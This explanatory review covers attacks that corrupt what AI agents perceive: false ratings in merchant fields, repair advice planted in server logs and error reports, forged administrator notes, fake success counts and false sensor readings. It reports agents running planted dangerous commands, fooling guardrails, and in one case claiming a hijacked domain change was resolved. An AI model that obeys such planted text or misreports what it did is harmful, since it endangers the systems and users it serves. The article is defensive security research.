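# Manipulating what AI systems perceive: poisoned telemetry, seeded signals and biased recommendations

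## How an AI system forms its picture of the world, and who can write to it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, looking things up and taking actions. People use agents to compare products, repair software, book travel and summarise research. For any particular task, an agent relies almost entirely on material that someone else produced, such as search results, product listings, emails, log files, sensor readings and notes saved from earlier sessions. The components that turn this material into input for the model make up the agent's perception layer. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can shift what the agent recommends without breaking into the model or contacting the user.

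Security researchers knew of the problem well before such agents existed. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes altered images that led vision systems to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Those attacks required careful changes to the image, whereas one false sentence in a shop listing can be enough to mislead an agent that reads ordinary text.

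### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the mechanism using Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program around the model puts the user's request in a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are operations the program can perform for the model, such as searching the web or running a command. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes its final message.

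Each new prompt in Codex normally contains the whole of the previous one. A false entry that arrives with the second tool call is therefore still in the prompt at the twentieth, and the model processes it again with each prompt. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may still contain the false entry.

Codex also labels messages in its prompt by role: system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of weight. Those labels don't distinguish between sources within a tool's output. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a browser tool that combines an article, its advertisements and its readers' contributions into one stream of text, so the agent has to infer who wrote each part from the wording alone. The paper calls this the agent perception gap.

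Their notation for the loop is useful because it pins down exactly what an attacker touches. Let *u* stand for the user's request. At step *t* the agent proposes a tool call *c*ₜ, the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the program adds that observation to the history. A whole run is the sequence (*u*, *c*₁, *o*₁, …, *c*_T, *o*_T, *a*_T), where *a*_T is the final answer or action. The attacker cannot alter the request, the agent's instructions or the tools. It controls one component *f* of one observation, and replaces the contents with a text *p*:

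õₜ = *o*ₜ[*f* ← *p*]

Everything else stays the same. Kariyappa and colleagues also require *f* to be something an outside party could plausibly write, such as a merchant's product description or the body of an email.

### What a false input costs the user

To say that a recommendation got worse, one needs a measure of how good it was. Recommendation quality means how close the recommended option comes to the best one available, judged by the user's interests, and statistics has a ready-made measure of the shortfall. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study a forecaster who may try out several options a limited number of times, with noisy results, and must then recommend one. They score the forecaster by simple regret:

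*r* = μ* − μ_J

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μ_J that of the recommended option *J*. A perfect recommendation has a regret of zero. The trials before the recommendation do not count, which suits an agent because reading bad listings does not matter if it settles on a good one. Bubeck and colleagues give the example of a cosmetics firm that tests several formulas for a cream, where only the formula it ends up selling matters. They prefer this score to marking a recommendation right or wrong because it shows how close a wrong choice was to the best one.

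The forecaster deals with random noise, so more trials improve its recommendations. More trials do not average out a planted falsehood, because each reading of the false field returns the same false value.

Suppose an agent recommends whichever option looks best in its inputs, and a seller inflates the apparent value of one option by an amount *b*. If that option is really worth *v* and the best one is worth *v**, the agent recommends the seller's option only when *v* + *b* exceeds *v**. The user then loses *v** − *v*, which is always less than *b* and doesn't grow if the seller exaggerates further. If the inflation is too small to change the ranking, the user loses nothing.

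In an example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The listing shows Honest Bowl with a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles with 3.9. The merchant behind Attacker Noodles controls a field of descriptive tags for its own restaurant and uses it to claim a platform rating of 4.9. The agent has both the genuine 3.9 and the claimed 4.9 in its prompt, but it accepts the claim and orders from Attacker Noodles. The user loses 4.5 − 3.9 = 0.6 rating points. By the arithmetic above, a claimed rating of 4.6 would have caused the same loss, while 4.4 would have caused none.

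### An order and a false fact

The same merchant could have used its tags to tell the agent, in words that seemed to come from the system's operator, to ignore other restaurants and buy from this one. That would be indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in outside content as if the user had given it. The 4.9 claim gives the agent a false picture of its environment instead of an instruction. In that picture, buying from the attacker is exactly what the user asked for. Kariyappa and colleagues call this kind of attack state corruption.

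The difference matters for a common safeguard called an action guardrail, a second model that reviews each tool call before the program executes it. In the experiments, the guardrail receives the user's request, the recent history and the proposed call. It blocks calls that the user did not authorise or that an instruction in a tool's output seems to have prompted. With the planted order, the history contains a visible attempt to take control, and the guardrail blocks the purchase. With the planted rating, the guardrail receives a request for the highest-rated restaurant, a listing in which the highest rating is 4.9, and a proposed order from the restaurant with that rating. The order is consistent with the record the attacker changed, and the guardrail has no other record to check it against.

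Measured results are less absolute than the example. Kariyappa and colleagues adapted VitaBench, a set of simulated delivery, in-store and travel-booking tasks, and let an automated attacker rewrite one merchant-controlled field up to ten times per task. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent, the guardrail cut the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker achieved its goal) from 84.1% to 29.0% for deliveries and from 89.3% to 50.0% for travel. It helped less with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted far better without the guardrail, and rates fell from 33–39% to 20–32%. The attacks in these tasks alter one detail of a step the user did request, such as a quantity, a date or an address, so a reviewer looking for unauthorised actions finds little to object to. The attacker also read the agent's and the guardrail's reasoning after every failure, which no real merchant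 can do, so the figures describe a very well-informed opponent. Kariyappa and colleagues' own defence, which screens tool outputs before they reach the agent, brought the rates much lower.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, drew a similar distinction a year earlier using two imaginary airline-ticket sellers. One offers tickets for £100 and tells the reader to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other offers tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter can look for the instruction in the first text, but the second text has the same wording whether it is an excellent offer or a fraud.

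Schlichtkrull sees the problem as misleading information, while Kariyappa and colleagues see it as information whose writer lacked the authority to supply it. In their account, merchant tags may not establish a platform rating, even a correct one. Authority is much easier to check than truth, but checking it doesn't catch every lie. A restaurant that describes a very spicy dish as mild is writing about its own food in a field it is allowed to fill in, yet the user is still misled. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also count state corruption as a kind of indirect prompt injection, whereas Schlichtkrull treats misleading data as a separate attack. Using separate terms is more practical, since defences that search for hidden commands work against injected instructions but not against misleading data.

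Models readily accept false facts. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether it belonged in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents; the most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%. The models dated from 2025, and the baseline test gave them no contrary evidence. Newer experiments found a similar problem with corrupted tools. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), two Claude models solved every graded mathematics problem when their tools worked. When the tools returned plausible wrong results, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and that of the more capable Sonnet to 81.5%, on fewer than thirty corrupted trials each. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) documents a case in which an agent questions a tool's result and mentions the correct value, but then gives the user the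 corrupted answer without warning.

An agent that receives misleading evidence may do worse than one that looked nothing up. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tests for this by comparing agents that receive accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none. The danger is greatest when misleading evidence keeps arriving and the agent never recovers. If only one early result is false, later accurate results give the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

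### Who the attacker is

An attacker can be described by what it can write to, what it knows, what it wants and how long the attack's effects last. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts threats in nearly the same way, by position, knowledge, goal and persistence.

According to the survey, an attacker needs only to place content somewhere in the agent's information environment, such as a web page, an email or a database record. A merchant can edit its own listing, a customer can post a review, and anyone whose requests a server records leaves traces in its log. Other attackers act earlier, by corrupting the data a model learns from. *MetaPI* (2026) distinguishes content that the agent must read to finish its task from content that it merely comes across. Whoever controls the incidental content has no legitimate role in the task. The owner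 of necessary content is a harder case because it has a rightful say in part of the matter. The noodle merchant, for example, is supposed to describe its food, and the description becomes an attack only when it makes claims about things the merchant has no right to decide.

**Knowledge.** NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers, with gray-box attackers in between. For agents, knowledge of the particular environment also matters, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats it and knowledge of the model as separate scales. An attacker promoting a restaurant needs to know almost nothing about the model and only has to guess that agents will compare ratings. How much an attacker must find out also depends on how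 narrow the target is. Schlichtkrull describes a range from text left online for any agent that finds it, through text tuned to one family of models, to text made for a single agent.

An attacker may aim to promote an option, demote one, or degrade recommendations generally, and the user's loss depends on which. With promotion, the user loses the difference in value between the best option and the attacker's. When the best option is demoted, the user loses the difference between it and the runner-up, so a rival far down the ranking gains nothing from demoting the leader alone. A saboteur who wants to degrade everything does not care which option wins. In NIST's terms, promotion and demotion violate a system's integrity, because they steer it towards an output the adversary chose, while general degradation comes closer to an attack on availability, which denies people reliable service. *MetaPI*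 distinguishes deflecting an action the agent would take anyway, for instance by changing the recipient of a payment, from adding an action nobody requested. A manipulated recommendation is usually a deflection, which gives a reviewer less to notice.

Some people plant misleading content for AI systems for reasons that aren't commercial. Schlichtkrull cites fake eBay listings from early 2025, when resellers were asking very high prices for scarce graphics cards. People posted the listings to catch automated buyers and included a warning for human readers. Schlichtkrull expects such "botbait" to spread as more people use agents, partly because many people will have fewer qualms about cheating a machine than a person.

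**Duration.** A false observation can disappear when the conversation ends, but the planted text may stay in the listing and mislead the next agent that reads it. The falsehood lasts longer if the agent saves it to its own memory or if it enters an organisation's document store, because it can then return in unrelated tasks without further effort from the attacker.

### Google DeepMind's "AI Agent Traps"

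The broadest classification comes from *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues. The paper defines a trap as content placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that visits it, and classifies each trap by the part of the agent's operation it targets.

| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands where software parses them but people do not see them |
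| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Skews conclusions through wording, framing and context |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupts stored memories, knowledge bases or examples the agent learns from |
| Behavioural control | Action | Issues explicit commands, for instance to send out private data |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Exploits the tendency of similar agents to react alike |
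| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to mislead the person who approves it |

Content injection and semantic manipulation are the classes that concern perception and reasoning. Content injection exploits the difference between what a browser displays and the page's underlying code. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. Semantic manipulation can work through text that is fully visible. For example, a seller who keeps calling a product "the industry-standard solution" gives no instruction and may make no checkable false claim, but the repeated phrase makes a model's summary more likely to favour the product.

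The restaurant example doesn't fit neatly into either class. The false rating sits in an ordinary field and contains no command, so it is not content injection as Franklin and colleagues define it. It is also more than slanted wording, because it replaces a number the choice depends on. Franklin and colleagues' "perception" category is narrower than the perception layer, which also includes the stored memories and knowledge bases they list under cognitive state.

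The evidence is stronger for some classes of trap than for others. Franklin wrote on X, as reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper's claims are more cautious. It describes content injection and behavioural control as comparatively well understood, and systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical threat expected to emerge as agents become common. In one systemic trap, an attacker scatters harmless-looking fragments across several sources for a group of agents to reassemble. The paper calls this trap "currently more hypothetical" and supports it with related attacks on language models.

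## False entries in logs and other operational telemetry

An online service usually runs as dozens of small programs on many machines. Engineers monitor these programs through telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a computer system records about its own operation. A log entry is a line of text about one event, such as a failed login. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as memory use or errors per minute. A trace records one request's path from program to program, so engineers can find where it slowed down or failed.

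Companies have begun to use AI agents to read telemetry, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, divide such an agent's work into three stages. First, an alert, a user's complaint or a schedule activates the agent. The agent then requests metrics, logs and traces over several rounds, choosing each query based on what it has found so far. Finally, it submits a root cause (the underlying fault) and a remediation (the change that should fix it). An engineer may carry out the remediation, or a second agent may do so directly.

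### How outsiders get text into the records

Many telemetry entries repeat text that an outsider typed, even though telemetry looks more trustworthy than a shop listing because the system writes it itself. For example, when someone tries to follow a user who does not exist, a social network's server logs the failure with the name entered, because an engineer investigating the failure will want to know it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which deals with agents that investigate intrusions, accepts that cloud providers should record such text faithfully. As a result, an intruder's words reach every program that later reads the log.

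Failed requests are especially useful to an attacker because applications tend to record errors with plenty of context, and anyone can cause an error by requesting a page that doesn't exist. The attacker can't edit old records or choose which details the application logs, so Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that maps an application's public entry points and sends them malformed requests containing the attacker's text. For every hundred requests, the tool produced about 75 tainted records in a simulated social network, 22 in a hotel-booking service and 5 or 6 in an online shop.

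### A false cause and a harmful fix

The attacker needs no password and no knowledge of the model behind the agent. The attacker first examines the application from outside, for instance to learn which web server it runs, and then writes a short text that gives a false cause for the trouble the agent will find and a fix that suits this cause but weakens the system. In Pasquini and colleagues' worked example, the text attributes a wave of page-not-found errors to the web server's lack of support for the current encryption standard. It recommends adding a new software source, which the attacker controls, and upgrading from there.

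Next the attacker sends the malformed requests, which put the text into the logs and raise the error rate enough to trigger an alert. The alert activates the agent. In the worked example, the agent checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use first. At its fifth step it opened the web server's log and found the tainted entries. It reported the planted cause as its diagnosis and the planted fix as the remedy. Once the fix is in place, the attacker can break in through the weakened software.

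Comparing the different kinds of telemetry is a natural safeguard. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of the field, proposes a simple version. A program summarises the metrics, traces and logs as three sets of features, φₘ, φₜ and φₗ, and treats them as consistent if their disagreement stays below a limit:

*d*(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ

The review warns that sources can agree and still be wrong. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, for example, the attacker causes real failures, so the metrics correctly show an increase in errors and the traces show the failed requests. Only the explanation in the log is false, and the metrics and traces contain no other explanation that could contradict it.

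### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates cloud services and their faults. They used all three of its applications (a social network, a hotel-booking service and a shop) and two types of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and draws on past failures. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three harmful fixes: installing software from a malicious source, returning a program to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

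The applications had no faults, so the attacker's requests were the only incident to investigate. A trial counted as a success if the agent recommended or carried out the fix the attacker wanted. Another model, o4-mini, judged the trials, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials overall, including 96% of those with GPT-4o and 84% of those with GPT-4.1, which more often detected that the tainted entries were malformed and contained repair advice that didn't belong there. The most resistant pairing, Flash with GPT-4.1, still accepted the harmful fix in 82% of trials. The attack worked most often when the fix was to return to an older version (93%, against 88% for each of the other fixes), probably because engineers often do that when an update causes trouble.

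The application mattered about as much as the model. The attack's success rate reached 97% on the social network, 92% in the shop and 82% in the hotel service. In the hotel service, an outsider could taint only the traces containing each request's web address, and URL encoding garbled the attacker's sentences. The attack did worse there than in the shop even though each request produced about four times as many tainted records, so the readability of the planted text seems to have mattered more than the number of copies.

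The hotel figures are slightly inconsistent. Pasquini and colleagues count 13 failures in the hotel trials, which would be a success rate of 78% in 60 trials, not the reported 82%. Eleven failures would give 82%, and would also fit the overall rate of 90% and the separate results for each agent, model and fix. But the percentages in their breakdown of the hotel failures are calculated from 13 failures. With 13 failures, the overall rate would be 89%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

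In a further test, the researchers had the agent inspect the system without an alert or any other report of trouble. They used only the most resistant pairing, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. An attacker who cannot trigger an alert can therefore plant the text and wait for the agent to inspect the system.

### Adversarial reward-hacking

Reward hacking usually means that an AI system takes a shortcut to score well on a badly specified goal without doing what its designers wanted. Pasquini and colleagues call their technique adversarial reward-hacking because the attacker plants the shortcut. An agent that has to produce a cause and a fix finds a ready-made pair, and can finish the task sooner by adopting it than by investigating further. The name is an analogy, since nobody trains or scores the agent during the attack.

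An order to abandon the task does nothing to help the agent complete it. To compare the two approaches, the researchers took ten standard prompt injections, such as a demand to ignore all earlier instructions or to play a character without ethical limits, and attached the harmful fix to each. They chose the conditions most favourable to the attacker, the social network with a ReAct agent on GPT-4o, and switched off the model's external safeguards. None of the injections succeeded in three attempts each. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the text as malicious, and in 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else. (These percentages fit 28 runs, although ten injections tried three times should make 30.)

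The ten injections were a weak test, however, because people had written them for chatbots, and several, such as a request for help with a novel, would look absurd in a server log. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, compared injections in finer detail, using GPT-4o mini as a security analyst. They added text to 120 records of simulated attacks and asked the model to label each record. Simply ordering the model to call the record harmless never worked. When the text was written as if by a security administrator who had approved the record, the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless.

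A claim of that kind still contains an instruction, so models can't simply be rejecting orders and accepting facts. A forged administrator's note looks like an entry in a security team's records, whereas "ignore previous instructions" matches a pattern that developers have trained models to resist. Pasquini and colleagues' planted fix is also worded as an instruction, but it succeeds because it fits the job the operator gave the agent.

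The result also depends on whether the model is asked for a label or a summary. In another test, Pandey and Bhujang planted a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of "benign". The model labelled only 17% of those records harmless, but when asked for a summary, it left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict in 96% of cases. Hardly any of these summaries explicitly labelled the record "benign", so a monitor that looked only for false labels would have missed nearly all of them.

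### Tests on newer models

Pasquini and colleagues first posted their study in August 2025, and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) ran a related test on eight models in April 2026. The benchmark contains 32 planted texts in cloud logs, error reports and the output of software builds. Some include a blatant override order, while others present a harmful command as a documented repair with an invented procedure number. Each model worked as a debugging assistant that could run commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah gave every model five attempts at each text, and ten clean records for comparison.

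| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
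| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

GPT-4o's 52.5% is far below the 96% that Pasquini and colleagues measured, but Shah used a stricter criterion. Shah required the agent's first dangerous command to match the planted one exactly, while Pasquini and colleagues accepted any equivalent recommendation. Shah also counted trials with any dangerous command, but this rate is evidence of the planted text's influence only if it is higher than the rate on clean records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none without it. The planted text apparently affected the model's behaviour even though the model flagged it as suspicious in 72% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with planted text and about as often on clean records, so its rate is not evidence of influence beyond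 copying.

Disguise made a large difference to whether GPT-4o ran planted commands. It resisted one text with an obvious override order in all five attempts, but when another text cited an invented procedure, it ran the command all five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted text as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but executed the rest.

Telling the models to report their findings without making any fixes brought the rate of copied commands below 2% for every model except Llama, which stayed at 30%. The instruction protects the system from immediate damage, but the result doesn't show that the reports were sound. Shah counted the commands the models ran, not the fixes they recommended, so a report could still pass the attacker's fix to an engineer as advice.

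In June 2026, the security company Tenet described a similar attack on commercial products through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites. A key visible in a site's public code lets anyone submit a report (The Hacker News, 2026). Tenet wrote false reports that resembled Sentry's own repair guidance, which a developer's coding agent would fetch when asked to fix open errors. Tenet reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests at more than 100 organisations. Some agents ran the code even after being told to ignore it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry acknowledged the problem but decided against a fundamental fix, calling it "technically not defensible", and blocked one piece of text instead.

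In August, Tenet showed that attackers can get planted text to an AI agent through a firewall's log. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to review the blocked requests, it followed the planted text in nine of ten attempts, pointed the company's web domain at the attacker and reported the matter as resolved. Tenet had a second AI agent refine the wording, using each refusal as a clue to what the target would accept, which made this a harder test than Shah's, which used fixed texts. However, ten attempts are few, and Tenet sells protection against such attacks.

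Results still vary widely between models. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) placed a customer's note in the failure message of a website-testing tool. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs. Larger comparisons on live infrastructure have only been planned. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a benchmark that plants text in the logs, events and tickets of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, but leaves the experiment to future work.

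### True details in a false diagnosis

Agents sometimes add accurate details that make the attacker's false explanation more convincing. In Pasquini and colleagues' worked example, the planted text said only that the web server didn't support the current encryption standard. The agent looked up the version installed, openresty/1.15.8.1rc1, and wrote in its diagnosis that this outdated version was causing the errors.

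An engineer who checks the version number will find that it matches, which may make the rest of the diagnosis look equally well researched. But the match isn't evidence that encryption caused the errors, because the server would have had the same version number either way. The engineer could test the causal claim by, for example, checking whether the failed requests had asked for pages that existed. Pasquini and colleagues expect the added details to help a harmful fix get past both human and automated reviewers, though they didn't measure this.

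A chain of agents can have a similar effect. In Tenet's August demonstration, Sentry's agent, Seer, read a false error report and adopted the fix in it. A coding agent then received the fix as Seer's finding and ran the attacker's code. The coding agent had reason to trust Seer, and by then nothing showed that the fix came from an unknown outsider.

### AIOpsShield

Existing detectors offered little protection in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, missed 85%. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes all text that outsiders can supply, without checking whether it is malicious.

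Such a drastic method would make an agent that compares products useless, because the agent needs to read the sellers' descriptions. Telemetry is different. An application writes its records in a limited set of formats, so a program can work out in advance which parts of each record are fixed and which come from outside. An agent can also usually diagnose a fault without knowing exactly what a visitor typed.

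Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a unique marker string to every entry point it can find, then searches the telemetry for that string. Any field where the marker appears could contain text written by an outsider. A language model helps to produce templates that identify and name these fields. During operation, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces outside text with a neutral label. For example, if someone enters a paragraph of repair advice as a username and the login fails, the agent sees a failed login by User#12. The same text always receives the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused forty failures. Engineers can still read the original records.

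The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. To measure how the labels affected performance when no attack was under way, they gave an agent 12 diagnostic and repair tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with the labels, a difference that chance could easily explain.

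Those 12 tasks all involved two faults, a wrongly configured network port and an unregistered database user, neither of which depends on what a visitor typed. Some real faults do depend on it. For example, an unusual character in a customer's name can crash a program, and the label would hide the character that the agent needed to find. An engineer would then have to go back to the original record.

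The protection also depends on finding every entry point. The repeated attacks came from the same tool that had built the templates, so they were unlikely to reveal a missed one. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, would search for a rare error that the setup never triggered. Pasquini and colleagues think defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code, but they acknowledge that some records may have no regular structure to match. AIOpsShield also can't stop an attacker who corrupts one of the agent's tools or another of its sources.

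Removing planted text from telemetry does not remove the underlying events. An outsider can still send a thousand failing requests, and the agent will still receive an accurate record of them. Without planted text, the attacker cannot suggest a particular fix to the agent, but might still provoke a predictable reaction, such as a restart.

### False success reports and altered measurements

Sometimes the only false information is a count. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often earlier programs ran successfully with them. An attacker submits false failure reports for a secure library and false success reports for a malicious one. The agent then rates the malicious library as more reliable and recommends it to later users. Zhang and colleagues constructed this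 scenario as an illustration and did not test it, so it provides no estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

The attack is plausible because relatively few false reports can change a ranking. Suppose the agent ranks libraries by their share of successful runs, and the secure one has succeeded in 980 of 1,000. A malicious library with 50 reports, all false successes, would have a perfect record and rank higher. Adding 100 false failures to the secure library's record would then lower its success rate from 98% to 89%. Requiring more reports before a library can rank would make the attack harder but would not prevent it. AIOpsShield's labels would not help, because the reports need not contain any text from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for a single account that supplies an unusually large share of the results.

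Researchers had studied altered telemetry before language-model agents took up this work. Pasquini and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Molina-Markham and colleagues, which showed that tampering with telemetry could indirectly poison network-defence agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning through trial and reward). In 2025, Burbano and colleagues steered similar agents by manipulating the signals they received. Both studies assumed an attacker who had already broken into part of the network and could change or invent records there. Pasquini and colleagues' attacker has no such access and can only add text through ordinary requests.

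*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the older line of work. It represents telemetry as a list of numbers and lets the attacker add a change δₜ at each moment, with its size limited by a parameter ε. It also assumes at least one trustworthy channel always remains. These limits make it possible to state guarantees for a defence, but they suit measurements better than log text, where a single plausible sentence can change the diagnosis and has no obvious numerical size.

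## False readings from sensors

A sensor reports a number, such as a temperature or a vibration level, so an attacker who controls one can't use it to plant an instruction or an explanation, as they could in a log. False numbers can still change what an AI system recommends, for instance by making a healthy machine look about to fail. Sensors also fail by accident, and engineers have long checked for bad readings by comparing each sensor with others that should agree with it.

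### The residual test

Suppose *m* sensors measure a system with *n* unknown quantities, where *m* is larger than *n*. The usual model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* the list of true values and *e* the random error of each sensor. *H* is a table of fixed numbers that converts any set of true values into the readings that perfect sensors would give. Because of the errors, there is usually no *x* that fits every reading exactly. The least-squares method picks the estimate x̂ that makes the squared differences between actual and predicted readings add up to the smallest total. If all the sensors are equally accurate, the solution is

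x̂ = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

The residual, *z* − *H*x̂, is the difference between the readings and the values calculated from the estimate. An alarm goes off when the residual's length, ‖*z* − *H*x̂‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms from random error they will accept.

Suppose three thermometers in one room all read 70. The only unknown is the room's temperature, so *H* is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. If an attacker raises one reading to 79, the estimate moves to 73 and the residuals are −3, −3 and 6. The residual vector's length is about 7.3, which is enough to trigger an alarm if the thermometers normally agree to within a degree or two. An engineer who then discards the reading with the largest residual, which is the altered one,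 gets an estimate of 70 again.

If the attacker raises two readings to 79, the estimate is 76 and the residuals are −6, 3 and 3. The alarm is just as strong, but the largest residual now belongs to the only accurate thermometer. Discarding that one leaves two false readings that agree. If the attacker raises all three, the estimate is 79 and every residual is zero.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the last case follows from a general rule. Let the attacker add a list of false amounts *a* to the readings, and suppose that *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*. The false readings are then the ones the sensors would have given if the true values had been *x* + *c*. The new estimate is

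x̂′ = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = x̂ + *c*

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − *H*x̂

This is the same residual as before the attack. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is and wherever the engineers set the threshold. In the thermometer example, *c* is 9 and *a* is (9, 9, 9). Raising only one reading would make *a* (0, 0, 9), which is not a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the residual would change.

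Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that distort one another's residuals. According to Liu and colleagues, all of those methods assumed that bad readings increase the residual, but readings of the form *Hc* do not.

The proof uses a linear model, in which doubling the true values doubles the readings. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found the same blind spot in nonlinear models. They trace it to the measurements themselves. If false readings match some physically possible state, a consistency test may not be able to distinguish them from real ones, regardless of what the attacker knew about the system.

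### What the attacker needs

To construct such readings deliberately, an attacker must know *H*, which describes how the whole system is connected, and be able to alter enough sensors. Liu and colleagues call both requirements strong, because operators usually keep the configuration secret and guard the equipment.

They also prove that control of any *m* − *n* + 1 sensors is always enough. For the three thermometers, that means all three. If two rooms have three thermometers each, *m* is 6 and *n* is 2, so the formula gives five, because an attacker with any five of the six must control every thermometer in at least one room. An attacker who can choose which sensors to control needs only the three in one room. The gap grows with the size of the system. In a simulated network with 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, the formula gives 824, but Liu and colleagues could usually insert a chosen error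 into one estimate by altering ten meters.

Protecting some of the sensors can make an undetectable attack impossible. If the attacker can't touch one of the three thermometers, its entry in *a* must be zero. Every entry of *Hc* is the same number here, so *c* must be zero as well, and no undetectable attack exists. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* showed that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is necessary and sufficient to rule out such attacks. Bi and Zhang (2013) explain in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that the protected sensors must be able to determine all the unknowns by themselves, which takes at least as many protected sensors as there are unknowns. That can mean several hundred in a large system, so Bi and Zhang worked out how to protect the most important quantities first.

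This guarantee covers only attacks that leave the residual unchanged. Suppose the alarm threshold for the thermometers is 3 and the protected one reads 70. An attacker who raises the other two readings to 73.6 moves the estimate to 72.4 with a residual of about 2.9, which doesn't trigger the alarm. Protecting one thermometer therefore still allows a small undetected error, but without that protection the error could be unlimited.

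Another option is to measure again with a different instrument, which takes time. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, Anand and Pappas (2026) simulated a team of robots, run by language models, that map a region while one compromised robot reports false values. The others can re-measure any spot, but each check takes effort away from mapping new ground. An unchecked false value enters the map with its full error. If a second robot checks it and the difference is too small to raise an alarm, the map averages the two values and keeps half the error.

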